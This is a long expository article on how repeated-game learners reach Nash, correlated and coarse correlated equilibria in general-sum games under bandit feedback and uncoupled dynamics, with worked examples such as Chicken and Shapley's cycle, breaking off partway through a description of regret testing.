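# Learning equilibria in general-sum games from bandit feedback

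## What are the players trying to learn, and what can they see?

Learning in games, a field between game theory and machine learning, studies players who play the same game repeatedly and adjust their play based on what they have earned. The players may be people, firms or computer programs. For example, they may be drivers who choose a route every morning, or sellers who reprice every hour against competitors whose costs they do not know. Most such games are general-sum, which means that the players' payoffs need not add up to a constant, so their interests partly conflict and partly agree. Players also often get little feedback. A driver learns how long the chosen route took but nothing about the other routes. Theorists call this bandit feedback, after the gambler at a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") who sees only what the chosen machine pays.

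What joint play can converge to under these conditions, and how fast, depends on the notion of equilibrium and on how much each player sees after a round.

Throughout, $n$ players play the same game in every round. Player $i$ has a finite set $A_i$ of $m_i$ actions. A profile $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ consists of one action from each player and gives player $i$ a payoff $u_i(a)$ between 0 and 1 (any bounded payoffs can be rescaled to this range). The actions of everyone except $i$ are written $a_{-i}$. In each round $t=1,\dots,T$, every player picks a mixed strategy $x_i^t$, a probability distribution over its own actions, and draws an action from it independently of the others. "Equilibrium" always refers to the single-round game, not the repeated game, where threats and punishments would allow many more equilibria.

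### Three notions of equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently and no player gains by deviating alone. Writing $u_i(x)$ for the expected payoff when everyone plays the mixed strategies $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, the condition is

$$u_i(x)\;\ge\;u_i(k,x_{-i})\qquad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every action } k\in A_i .$$

The other two notions drop independence. Imagine a referee who draws a whole profile $a$ from a joint distribution $\sigma$ that everybody knows, and then privately tells each player its own part of the draw. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium (CE) if obeying is always best, provided the others obey. Formally, for every player $i$ and every function $\phi:A_i\to A_i$ that replaces recommended actions with other ones,

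$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}[u_i(a)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}[u_i(\phi(a_i),a_{-i})].$$

The referee can be a person or a device. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, gives the familiar example of a traffic light. A driver who sees green knows that the cross street has red, so going is the best reply.

A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) protects only against a player who ignores the referee altogether and commits in advance to one fixed action:

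$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}[u_i(a)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}[u_i(k,a_{-i})]\qquad\text{for every } i \text{ and every } k\in A_i .$$

Learners reach these equilibria only approximately. Subtracting $\varepsilon$ from the right-hand side of each inequality gives an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, an $\varepsilon$-CE and an $\varepsilon$-CCE, in which no deviation of the relevant kind gains more than $\varepsilon$ on average. Results on approximate CE need careful comparison because papers define $\varepsilon$ differently. Roughgarden's version allows a gain of up to $\varepsilon$ after each recommendation. This is stricter, since disobeying a rare recommendation may gain much more than $\varepsilon$ but barely change the average. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) allows $\varepsilon$ for each pair of a recommended action and a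 replacement, weighted by how often the recommendation comes. This is looser than the first definition by a factor of up to $m_i$. The three versions agree at $\varepsilon=0$.

The three sets are nested. Every CE is a CCE, because committing to action $k$ is the same as using the constant function $\phi(j)=k$, and a CE rules out gains from every $\phi$. Every Nash equilibrium, read as a joint distribution, is a CE. The players randomise independently, so a player learns nothing about the others' actions from a recommendation, and the best response to it is the best fixed action, which gains nothing at a Nash equilibrium. The Nash equilibria are exactly the CCEs in which the players act independently, because a CCE rules out gains from switching to a fixed action, and under independent play this is the Nash condition.

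Rock-paper-scissors shows how weak a CCE can be. Let a win be worth 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0, and suppose the referee names the same sign to both players, chosen uniformly at random. If both follow the referee, they always draw, and each scores 1/2. A player who instead commits in advance to any one sign meets each of the three signs equally often and still averages 1/2, so the distribution is a CCE. But a player who hears "Rock" knows that the opponent has heard it too and can win every time with Paper, so the distribution is far from a CE.

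### The game of Chicken

Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can Dare or Yield. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff. The payoffs are unscaled to make them easier to read; dividing by 7 would bring them into the standard range.

| | Dare | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Yield** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

The game has two pure Nash equilibria, in which one player dares and the other yields. The one who dares would drop from 7 to 6 by yielding, and the one who yields would drop from 2 to 0 by daring. If the opponent dares with probability $p$, Dare earns $7(1-p)$ and Yield earns $2p+6(1-p)$. These are equal at $p=1/3$, so there is also a mixed equilibrium in which both players dare with probability 1/3. In it, each earns 14/3 on average, and they crash in an average of one round out of nine.

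Now let the referee put probability 1/3 on each cell except (Dare, Dare). By symmetry, it is enough to check the two recommendations for one player. A player who hears "Dare" knows that the other has heard "Yield", so obeying earns 7 and disobeying earns 6. After "Yield", the other player is equally likely to have heard either word, so obeying earns $(2+6)/2=4$ on average and disobeying earns $(0+7)/2=3.5$. Both players therefore obey, they never crash, and each earns $(7+2+6)/3=5$ on average.

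*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) used this game to show that correlation can achieve more than switching among Nash equilibria. The payoffs of the three Nash equilibria total 9, 9 and 28/3, so no lottery over them can total more than 28/3, while the CE totals 10. Both obedience constraints hold strictly, so the referee can raise the total further by moving weight towards (Yield, Yield) until a player who hears "Yield" is indifferent between obeying and deviating. The best CE puts weight 1/2 on (Yield, Yield) and 1/4 on each of the two pure equilibria, and each player earns 5.25.

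CE and CCE are the same in Chicken. Each player has only two actions, so committing to Dare changes a player's action only when the recommendation was Yield, and the two concepts impose the same constraints. They can differ only when a player has at least three actions, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Aumann gives one reason why players without a referee might end up near a CE. If they start from a common prior over everything uncertain, including one another's choices, and each maximises its expected payoff given what it knows, then the distribution of their actions is a CE. But a common prior is a strong assumption for players who do not know each other's payoffs. Repeated play can also lead to the set of CE, and it needs no prior. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that the shared history of play is itself a coordination device, so we should not expect the players' behaviour to be independent at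 the end.

### Regret

The bridge from individual learning to equilibrium is regret, a measure that concerns one player's own payoffs. Let $u_i^t(k)$ be the expected payoff that action $k$ would have earned player $i$ in round $t$, given the mixed strategies that the others used in that round. External regret compares what the player earned with what the best single fixed action would have earned:

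$$\mathrm{Reg}_i^T=\max_{k\in A_i}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(u_i^t(k)-\sum_{j\in A_i}x_i^t(j)\,u_i^t(j)\Big).$$

Swap regret lets the comparison replace each action separately, every time the player used it:

$$\mathrm{SwapReg}_i^T=\max_{\phi:A_i\to A_i}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j\in A_i}x_i^t(j)\,\big(u_i^t(\phi(j))-u_i^t(j)\big).$$

Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, since constant functions are among the permitted $\phi$, and it can be far larger. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors both play Rock, then Paper, then Scissors, and keep repeating this cycle. After any full number of cycles, each player has zero external regret but a swap regret of $T/2$, because each could have won every round by replacing each sign with the one that beats it.

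Both regret measures hold the other players' past behaviour fixed. If a driver in Chicken had dared in every round, the opponent might well have learned to yield, but neither measure accounts for that. A player with low regret has therefore done well against what the others did, though another way of playing the repeated game might have earned a higher payoff.

The link to equilibrium takes only a few lines. Suppose that every player's average external regret, $\mathrm{Reg}_i^T/T$, is at most $e$. Let $\sigma^t$ be the joint distribution of play in round $t$, the product of the players' mixed strategies, and let $\bar\sigma=\frac1T\sum_t\sigma^t$ be its average over time. Since expectations are linear, for any player $i$ and any fixed action $k$,

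$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\bar\sigma}[u_i(k,a_{-i})]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\bar\sigma}[u_i(a)]=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(u_i^t(k)-\sum_{j}x_i^t(j)u_i^t(j)\Big)\le\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_i^T}{T}\le e .$$

The left-hand side is what player $i$ would gain by committing to $k$ against the averaged joint play. No such gain exceeds $e$, which is the condition for an $e$-CCE. With a function $\phi$ in place of the fixed action $k$, the same argument shows that $\bar\sigma$ is an $e$-CE if average swap regret is at most $e$. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito, 2026) states this second result in the same form and credits it to Foster and Vohra (1997).

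The converse also holds. Taking the maximum over $k$ turns the first inequality into an equality, so the averaged play is an $e$-CCE only if every player's average regret is at most $e$. Hart and Mas-Colell prove the matching equivalence for CE, using the actions drawn rather than the players' mixed strategies. The empirical distribution, which is the frequency of each action profile, then converges. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (2023) contains the finite-time version: if no player's swap regret over $T$ rounds exceeds $R(T)$, the empirical distribution is an $R(T)/T$-CE.

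So the problem of reaching a CCE or a CE splits into $n$ separate problems, one per player. Each player has to keep its own regret low, and it can work on this without knowing what the others want. In 1957, James Hannan proved that a suitable procedure drives a player's average external regret to zero whatever the others do.

The result applies only to the joint record of play, and averaging each player's behaviour separately can give something quite different. Suppose that the two drivers in Chicken alternate between (Dare, Yield) and (Yield, Dare). Every round is a Nash equilibrium, the joint record is a CE, and each player earns 4.5 per round, which is more than any fixed action would have earned (4 at best). Each driver dares half the time, and if both did so independently, they would crash in a quarter of the rounds. Against an opponent who dares half the time, Yield earns 4 and Dare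 only 3.5, so the separate averages do not form a Nash equilibrium. The theorem also does not guarantee that play settles down. Hart and Mas-Colell note that the record may approach the set of correlated equilibria without approaching any one point in it, and the players' current strategies may keep changing forever.

### What a player sees after each round

Regret is defined the same way whatever the players observe, but what they observe varies widely. The most generous standard assumption is full-information feedback, where player $i$ sees $u_i^t(k)$ after round $t$ for every action $k$ it has, including those it did not play. Tsuchiya and colleagues use this assumption, which is also standard in most research on very fast convergence.

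With less information, a player sees its own payoff and the actions the others drew, but not the probabilities behind them. If it also knows its own payoff function, it can work out what each of its actions would have earned against those draws. These payoffs are a noisy version of the full-information list, and the noise comes only from the opponents' randomising. A player that does not know its payoff function has to learn it entry by entry, but it can tell which entry it has seen. *Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes earlier work on this combination in zero-sum games.

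Under strict bandit feedback, the player sees only the payoff of the action it took. That payoff may be noisy. In *The Harder Path* (2026), a study of zero-sum games, the players receive a loss between 0 and 1 that is random even when their actions are fixed.

Chicken illustrates the differences. Suppose the row player yields in a round in which the opponent dares with probability 1/3 and the opponent's sampled action is Dare. Under full information, the row player sees an expected payoff of 14/3 for each of its actions. If it instead sees the opponent's action and knows its own payoffs, it can work out that Dare would have given 0 and Yield gave 2. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the 2. Someone with the payoff table could infer from this that the opponent dared, but the bandit player has no table and may not even know that it has an opponent. It has to play Dare to learn the payoff from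 Dare. It also cannot calculate its own regret and can only estimate it from rounds in which it tried other actions.

### Uncoupled learning

The other restriction concerns what players know about each other. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning process uncoupled if how a player adjusts its strategy does not depend on the other players' payoff functions. The adjustment may depend on the player's own payoff function and on the others' past play. So if two games differ only in the other players' payoffs, an uncoupled player must behave the same way in both after the same history of play.

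In their example of a process that is not uncoupled, the game has a single Nash equilibrium, and every player moves its strategy steadily towards its part of that equilibrium. Convergence is certain, but the players learn nothing, because each needs everyone's payoffs from the start to know where to move. Players who could use that information could instead compute an equilibrium before the first round, agree on a way to choose if there are several, and play it from then on. Requiring the process to be uncoupled rules this out, so the players still have to learn.

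Completely uncoupled dynamics also restrict players to bandit feedback. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (Talebi, 2013) defines an uncoupled player as one that conditions on its own payoff function and the past actions of all players, whereas a completely uncoupled player conditions only on its own past actions and the payoffs it received. It need not know how many other players there are. This condition is also called "payoff-based", "radically uncoupled" or "the unknown game". Recent computer-science papers use "uncoupled" more loosely. In *The Harder Path*, for instance, it means that the algorithm controls the two players independently, with no active communication between them. Since those players also have only bandit feedback, their dynamics are completely uncoupled in Talebi's sense.

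Both conditions normally hold when the learners are separate. Hart and Mas-Colell observe that it is much easier to see what other players do than why they do it. A shop can see a rival's prices on a website, for example, but not the rival's costs. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) adds that a player may not know how the others will adapt, or which equilibrium to aim for. In the design of markets and voting rules, Leonid Hurwicz required a mechanism to be "privacy-preserving", and Hart and Mas-Colell treat that requirement as the counterpart of their own.

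Both conditions restrict only the players' information. They don't limit memory or computing power, or assume that the players are rational in any particular way. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* gives a procedure that meets even the stricter condition, complete uncoupledness, and under which every limit point of the empirical distribution is a CE. How much information uncoupledness withholds depends on the game. A player who knows its own payoff function, and knows that the game is a two-player zero-sum one, can work out the opponent's payoffs by changing the sign of its own. In a general-sum game, a player's own payoffs may reveal nothing about the other player's.

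## Why does learning get harder once the game is not zero-sum?

In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players have low external regret, their time-averaged strategies together form an approximate Nash equilibrium. Each player averages its own strategies, so the players need no referee or joint record of play. One step in the proof of this result fails in general-sum games.

### The zero-sum guarantee

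Let $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$ be the two players' average strategies over $T$ rounds, $\bar u_1$ and $\bar u_2$ the average payoffs they earned, and $r_i=\mathrm{Reg}_i^T/T$ their average regrets. Against a single opponent, a player's expected payoff is linear in the opponent's strategy. If player 1 had played action $k$ throughout, it would therefore have earned $u_1(k,\bar x_2)$ per round. By the definition of regret,

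$$\max_k u_1(k,\bar x_2)=\bar u_1+r_1,\qquad \max_k u_2(\bar x_1,k)=\bar u_2+r_2 .$$

Now let $g_i$ be the most that player $i$ could gain by deviating from the pair $\bar x=(\bar x_1,\bar x_2)$. Subtracting $u_i(\bar x)$ from each equation and adding the two gives

$$g_1+g_2=r_1+r_2+\big(\bar u_1+\bar u_2\big)-\big(u_1(\bar x)+u_2(\bar x)\big).$$

This holds in every two-player game. Only the next step uses the assumption that payoffs sum to zero. Under that assumption, both brackets are zero whatever the players did, so $g_1+g_2=r_1+r_2$. Neither gain can be negative, because the best action earns at least as much as any mixture. Each gain is therefore at most $r_1+r_2$, and the averages form an $(r_1+r_2)$-Nash equilibrium. The same bound holds if the payoffs sum to any other constant, because the brackets then cancel.

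Roughgarden combines a version of this argument with a standard no-regret rule to show that, under full-information feedback, the players' average strategies form an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium after a number of rounds proportional to $\log(m_1+m_2)/\varepsilon^2$. Neither player has to use the fact that the game is zero-sum.

The same algebra shows that in any CCE of a zero-sum game, the players' separate frequencies form a Nash equilibrium and each player gets the equilibrium payoff. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, a review for economists, makes the stronger claim that Nash equilibrium, CE and CCE coincide in these games. That is true of payoffs and separate frequencies, but not of joint distributions. The referee who names the same sign to both players of rock-paper-scissors produces a CCE that is not a CE.

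### Where the proof fails in Chicken

The drivers who alternate between (Dare, Yield) and (Yield, Dare) each earn 0.5 per round more than the best fixed action would have, so their average regrets are $-0.5$. Yet their separate averages, half Dare and half Yield, are not a Nash equilibrium. The drivers' payoffs total 9 in every round they play, but averaging their play separately discards the timing they learned. If each dared independently half the time, they would sometimes crash, and their payoffs would total only 7.5 on average. By the equation above, the gains from deviating therefore sum to $-1+9-7.5=0.5$, or 0.25 for each driver.

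A stricter measure of regret would not help, because the drivers play a Nash equilibrium in every round of the alternation and so have no swap regret either. Their success is impossible in a zero-sum game, where total regret equals $g_1+g_2$ and so cannot be negative. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) expresses total regret in zero-sum games using only the players' summed strategies, without recording which strategy each player used in which round.

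### No value to aim at, and no agreement on an equilibrium

Players in a zero-sum game also don't have to coordinate on which equilibrium to play. A strategy is min-max if it maximises the payoff its player is guaranteed whatever the opponent does. Roughgarden proves that a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game exactly when both are min-max. Whether a strategy is min-max does not depend on the opponent's strategy, so equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, meaning that the players are still in equilibrium if they take their strategies from different equilibria. All equilibria also give a player the same payoff, called the value of the game.

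In Chicken, if each driver plays its part of the equilibrium it prefers, both dare and they crash. If each plays its part of the one the other prefers, both yield and earn 6, which is a good outcome but not an equilibrium. Even if the drivers knew the full payoff table, they would still need some way to agree on who yields. Game theorists call this problem equilibrium selection.

A mixed equilibrium that favours neither player can leave both worse off than either pure equilibrium would. In Roughgarden's example, Alice prefers Italian food and Bob prefers Thai, but both would rather eat together than alone. Eating together is worth 2 to the one who gets the preferred restaurant and 1 to the other, and eating alone is worth 0. Besides the two equilibria in which they eat together, there is one in which each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. They then eat alone five times out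 of nine, and each earns 2/3 on average, which is less than the 1 either would get from eating together at the other's favourite.

The learner also has no single value to aim at. A driver in Chicken can guarantee itself only 2, by always yielding, but its payoff in the three equilibria is 2, 14/3 or 7. Low regret keeps a learner's average payoff close to its guarantee or above it, because the best fixed action in hindsight earns at least the guaranteed amount. In a zero-sum game, the two players' guarantees add up to the total payoff available, so when both have low regret, each earns about its guarantee. In Chicken, the guarantees total 4 but the drivers can earn up to 12 between them, so low regret leaves their payoffs largely undetermined.

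Minimising regret may not even make the long-run average of play converge. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) proves that, for any two CCEs of a finite game, some regret-minimising algorithms make the average swing between them forever, coming arbitrarily close to each. Such algorithms exist for zero-sum games too, but there the swings don't affect the players' payoffs, because every CCE gives the players the value of the game.

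### Shapley's cycle

The players' learning can also keep their strategies from settling. The classic example uses fictitious play, a rule George Brown proposed around 1950. In each round, a player chooses the action that would do best against the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. The rule is uncoupled because the player needs to know its own payoffs and see the opponent's actions, but doesn't need to know the opponent's payoffs.

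Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that when two players use fictitious play in a zero-sum game, the frequencies of their actions approach the set of Nash equilibria. The frequencies may keep drifting within that set, and *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) constructs zero-sum games in which they never settle on one equilibrium, however the players break ties. Koichi Miyasawa later extended Robinson's result to all games with two players and two actions each, and for a while researchers conjectured that it held in general.

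In 1964, Shapley, in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, refuted the conjecture with three actions per player. His numerical example has these payoffs:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **3** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The row player wants to match the column player's number. The column player wants to be one below the row player's number, with 3 counting as one below 1. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses each of the three numbers with equal probability.

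Suppose they start at (1, 1), where the row player scores.

1. The column player does better with 3 against a row player who plays 1, so play moves to (1, 3).
2. The row player goes on playing 1 until the column player has played 3 more often than 1. Then it switches, and play moves to (3, 3).
3. The column player eventually responds to the 3s by choosing 2, which gives (3, 2).
4. The row player follows to (2, 2).
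5. The column player moves on to 1, which gives (2, 1).
6. The row player follows to (1, 1), and the cycle starts again.

The runs get longer because each player responds to all past rounds. The more often the column player has chosen 1, the more 3s it takes to outweigh them. Shapley calculated that each run at (1, 1) eventually lasts almost ten times as long as the one a cycle earlier (the factor is $\theta^6$, where $\theta\approx1.466$ solves $\theta^3-\theta^2=1$). Each run makes up about a third of all rounds played by the time it ends, so the frequencies keep oscillating.

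Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, simulated a closely related game with the same equilibrium. After 100,000 rounds, the first player's frequencies were about 31%, 60% and 9%, and after a million rounds they were 39%, 6% and 55%. But when Ganzfried drew 100,000 random pairs of initial strategies, about a third of them led to within 0.0001 of equilibrium. Restarting is therefore a practical way to compute an equilibrium of this game, but separate players who learn as they play cannot rely on starting from one of those pairs.

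Shapley's players nevertheless end up with low regret. Hartline proves that an imaginary player who always picked the action with the best record, including the current round, would earn at least as much as the best fixed action. A player using fictitious play differs from this imaginary one only in rounds when the leading action changes. Since the runs lengthen geometrically, the number of such rounds grows only like $\log T$, and average regret goes to zero. The joint frequencies of play therefore approach the set of CCEs, while each player's own frequencies stay away from the Nash equilibrium. *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* (2013) proves that a continuous-time version of the rule converges to the set of CCEs in two-player games in general. The players also earn more by cycling than they would at the Nash equilibrium, because one of them scores in every round and their payoffs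 total 1 instead of 2/3.

Smoother rules follow the same six steps, so the rule's abrupt switching does not explain the cycle. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, note that the cycle also appears under multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret algorithm that gradually shifts probability towards actions that have done well. For the continuous-time versions of both rules, they prove that a cycle is stable under one exactly when it is stable under the other. They also prove that a cycle of action profiles is stable if any player who deviates out of it loses by doing so. This condition depends only on how each player ranks the outcomes, so small changes to the payoffs do not remove the cycle. James Jordan showed in 1993 that three players with two actions each are enough to produce such a cycle.

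Shapley explained that fictitious play can fail only in games that combine coordination with competition. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) illustrates this by splitting his game into a part in which the players' interests are identical and a zero-sum part. Fictitious play converges in games of either kind, but it can fail in the sum of the two.

### Which structure helps?

Games of pure coordination belong to a larger class called potential games. In a potential game, there is a single function $\Phi$ of all players' actions such that whenever one player alone changes its action, the change in its payoff equals the change in $\Phi$. Chicken is a potential game, with $\Phi$ equal to 0 if both drivers dare, 1 if both yield, and 2 if only one dares. For example, a driver who switches from Yield to Dare against a yielding opponent gains 1, and $\Phi$ rises from 1 to 2.

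If players revise one at a time, and only when they gain more than $\varepsilon$, each move raises $\Phi$ by more than $\varepsilon$. With payoffs between 0 and 1, $\Phi$ can vary by at most $n$, so after at most $n/\varepsilon$ moves the players are at an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. Taking turns matters because if both drivers in Chicken revise at once, they can jump between (Yield, Yield) and (Dare, Dare) forever. Chicken also shows that a potential doesn't make equilibria interchangeable.

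Finding an exact Nash equilibrium can be hard even in games that have a potential. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, study one such class of games, in which drivers choose routes through a road network where delays grow with traffic. They show that finding an exact equilibrium, even a mixed one, is CLS-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems in CLS, a subclass of PPAD, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for it.

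The zero-sum proof extends to some games with many players. In a polymatrix game, each player chooses one action, uses it in a separate two-player game with each of its neighbours in a network, and receives the sum of its payoffs from those games. The payoff from a fixed action is therefore still linear in the opponents' average strategies. If all the players' payoffs also sum to zero, the earlier calculation gives $\sum_i g_i=\sum_i r_i$, and the players' separate average strategies again form an approximate Nash equilibrium. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) describes how to compute equilibria of these games by linear programming, as in the two-player case. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024) analyses learning rules based on best responses, which reach an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium in a number of rounds polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

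However, the value is no longer unique, because a player's payoff can differ between equilibria. Suppose one player must pay 1 to either of two neighbours, who have no choices to make. Each pairwise game is zero-sum and the payer loses 1 either way, so either payment is an equilibrium. But each neighbour receives 1 in one equilibrium and 0 in the other.

Without the network structure, requiring three players' payoffs to sum to zero barely restricts the game. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if one adds a dummy player with a single action who receives minus the others' total payoff. Roughgarden uses this construction to point out that three-player zero-sum games are at least as general as two-player games with arbitrary payoffs. In Chicken with a dummy, the dummy averages $-9$ per round when the drivers alternate, but it would average $-7.5$ if each driver randomized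 independently with the same action frequencies. The payoffs now sum to zero, but the proof fails at the linearity step instead, because the dummy's payoff depends on how the two drivers' actions combine.

In a team zero-sum game, two teams have exactly opposed interests, and teammates receive the same payoff but randomise independently. If teammates could coordinate their randomisation perfectly, each team would act as one player and the game would be an ordinary two-player zero-sum game. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves that without such coordination, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as in a general-sum game. This is true even with two players on each team, and the result also holds for approximate equilibria whose error shrinks only polynomially with the size of the game.

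Learning is also hard in polymatrix team games with more players, where each interaction is between two players, and teammates play coordination games with one another and zero-sum games against the other side. Players can learn approximate equilibria quickly when all the interactions are of one kind, but not when both kinds are present, unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. If one side has a single player, the problem is CLS-complete, though it is only known to be hard for exponentially small errors. For two larger teams, it remains open how hard it is to get within a fixed error, such as 0.01.

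## Can players who do not know each other's payoffs reach Nash equilibrium at all?

Uncoupled players in a general-sum game may be unable to infer one another's payoffs. Whether they can still reach a Nash equilibrium depends on whether they are allowed to randomise, how much they are allowed to remember, and how exact the equilibrium has to be.

### Smooth, deterministic dynamics

In Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 model, players adjust their mixed strategies continuously over time. An uncoupled dynamic has the form

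$$\dot x_i=F_i(x;u_i)\qquad\text{for every player } i,$$

where $\dot x_i$ is the rate at which player $i$'s strategy changes. The dynamic is deterministic, has no memory beyond the current strategies, and is smooth (each $F_i$ is continuously differentiable).

Hart and Mas-Colell make the task easier for such dynamics by considering only games with a single Nash equilibrium. They require convergence to it from every starting point. They also require small deviations from it to die out exponentially, which means that all eigenvalues of the Jacobian there (the matrix of partial derivatives of the $F_i$) have negative real parts. They prove that for certain games, no uncoupled dynamic can meet these requirements both in the game itself and in all games with nearly the same payoffs, however small the permitted difference.

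James Jordan's three-player game shows why. The players sit in a circle, and each chooses Heads or Tails and wants to mismatch the next player. Player $i$ earns $a_i$ for Heads against Tails, 1 for Tails against Heads, and 0 for a match, where every $a_i$ is close to 1. Let $x_i$ now be the probability that player $i$ plays Heads. In the only equilibrium everyone mixes, so each player must be indifferent between its actions. Heads earns player $i$ an average of $a_i(1-x_{i+1})$ and Tails earns $x_{i+1}$, so

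$$x_{i+1}=\frac{a_i}{1+a_i}.$$

Player 1's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on $a_3$, which belongs to the player trying to mismatch player 1, and not on player 1's own payoffs. The proof derives a contradiction from this, starting from the game in which every $a_i$ is 1 and everyone plays Heads half the time.

1. Pick any $y$ close to 1/2 and change only player 3's payoff, to $a_3=y/(1-y)$. The equilibrium moves to $(y,1/2,1/2)$.
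2. A dynamic that converges in the new game must leave player 1 at rest at this point.
3. Player 1 has the same payoffs in both games. By uncoupledness, it must also be at rest at $(y,1/2,1/2)$ in the original game.
4. This holds for every $y$ close to 1/2, so $\partial F_1/\partial x_1=0$ at the original equilibrium.
5. The same reasoning applies to the other players, so the diagonal of the Jacobian is zero. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, so they cannot all have negative real parts.

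If player 1 drifts away from 1/2 while the others stay there, it has no reason to return. It is indifferent between its actions, and its new strategy would be part of an equilibrium for some other payoff of player 3.

Changing $a_2$ as well shows that player 1's movement cannot respond to $x_3$ either, at least to first order. Each player then responds only to the next one, and the eigenvalues are the three cube roots of a single real number. If that number is not zero, at least one root has a positive real part, and some small deviations grow. If it is zero, the linear analysis does not determine whether nearby play converges to the equilibrium. The theorem therefore does not rule out dynamics that approach equilibrium more slowly than exponentially.

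Earlier impossibility results, beginning with Shapley's, relied on the assumption that players move towards actions with higher payoffs. This result holds whether or not players behave sensibly, so not knowing each other's payoffs is enough to cause the failure. Uncoupled players can still reach the set of correlated equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half seriously, a "Coordination Conservation Law" under which some coordination must be present either in the equilibrium concept or in the dynamic.

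### Random search with two rounds of recall

Players that may randomise can instead try actions at random until the group reaches an equilibrium, and then stop. Knowing when to stop is difficult because no player can tell whether the others are also playing best replies. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, worked out how much memory this takes. Their players see everyone's actions after each round, know their own payoff functions, and use a rule that does not change with time. If the rule could change with time, players could use the opening rounds to signal their payoffs through their actions, which would defeat the purpose of uncoupledness.

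Remembering only the last round is not enough, even when the game has a pure equilibrium. In this game, the only one is (C, C):

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

In every cell, at least one player is playing a best reply. That player must repeat its action, because it does not know the opponent's payoffs, and the cell could be the only pure equilibrium. From a cell where neither plays C, only one player can move, so they cannot both switch to C. In a cell where exactly one plays C, the other is playing a best reply and does not move. The players therefore never reach (C, C) from any other cell. This problem does not arise in two-player games where best replies are always unique, but it does in three-player games.

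If players remember the last two rounds, a simple rule leads them to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. A player repeats their action if nobody changed actions between those two rounds and their own action is a best reply to the others'. Otherwise, the player picks an action uniformly at random.

Once a pure equilibrium is played twice in a row, everyone repeats it forever. If any other profile is played twice in a row, at least one player is not playing a best reply and randomises, which can break the repetition and restart everyone's search. From any state, the players have a positive probability of reaching a repeated equilibrium within three rounds, so they eventually reach one with probability 1.

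Under the rule, both drivers in Chicken effectively toss coins until the same pure equilibrium comes up twice in a row, which takes ten rounds on average. But with ten players, two actions each and a single pure equilibrium, the chance that two successive uniform draws both hit it is only about one in a million.

To find mixed equilibria, players can look for repeated blocks of rounds instead of repeated single rounds, and treat the frequencies of actions within a block as mixed strategies. For every $\varepsilon>0$, Hart and Mas-Colell construct a rule with finite recall under which the long-run joint frequencies of play converge to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium with probability 1.

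However, no rule of this kind can make the strategies used in each round converge in every game. Suppose a player remembers only the last $R$ rounds and the game's only equilibrium is fully mixed. Eventually, some profile will come up $R$ times in a row by chance. A player whose action in that profile is its best reply cannot tell this game from another in which the profile is the only equilibrium and everyone has settled on it. The player should keep mixing in the first game and stick to its action in the second, but its rule makes it behave the same way in both. The player can avoid this problem by storing a note that the search is over, which takes only finite memory but may refer to events more than $R$ rounds ago.

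### Regret testing

The rules above require players to see one another's actions. *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) gives a rule for players who see only their own payoffs and may not know that they have an opponent. Each player divides time into "days" of many rounds and proceeds as follows.

1. It keeps one mixed strategy for the whole day, chosen from a fine grid of possible strategies.
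2. In each round, with a small probability, it ignores this strategy and experiments with an action chosen uniformly at random.
3. At the end of the day, it compares its average payoff from ordinary rounds with the average from its experiments with each action. The difference estimates how much more it would have earned per round by playing that action all day.
4. If any difference exceeds a fixed tolerance, it draws a new strategy at random, and every strategy on the grid has at least some minimum chance of being drawn. Otherwise, it keeps the old strategy for another day.

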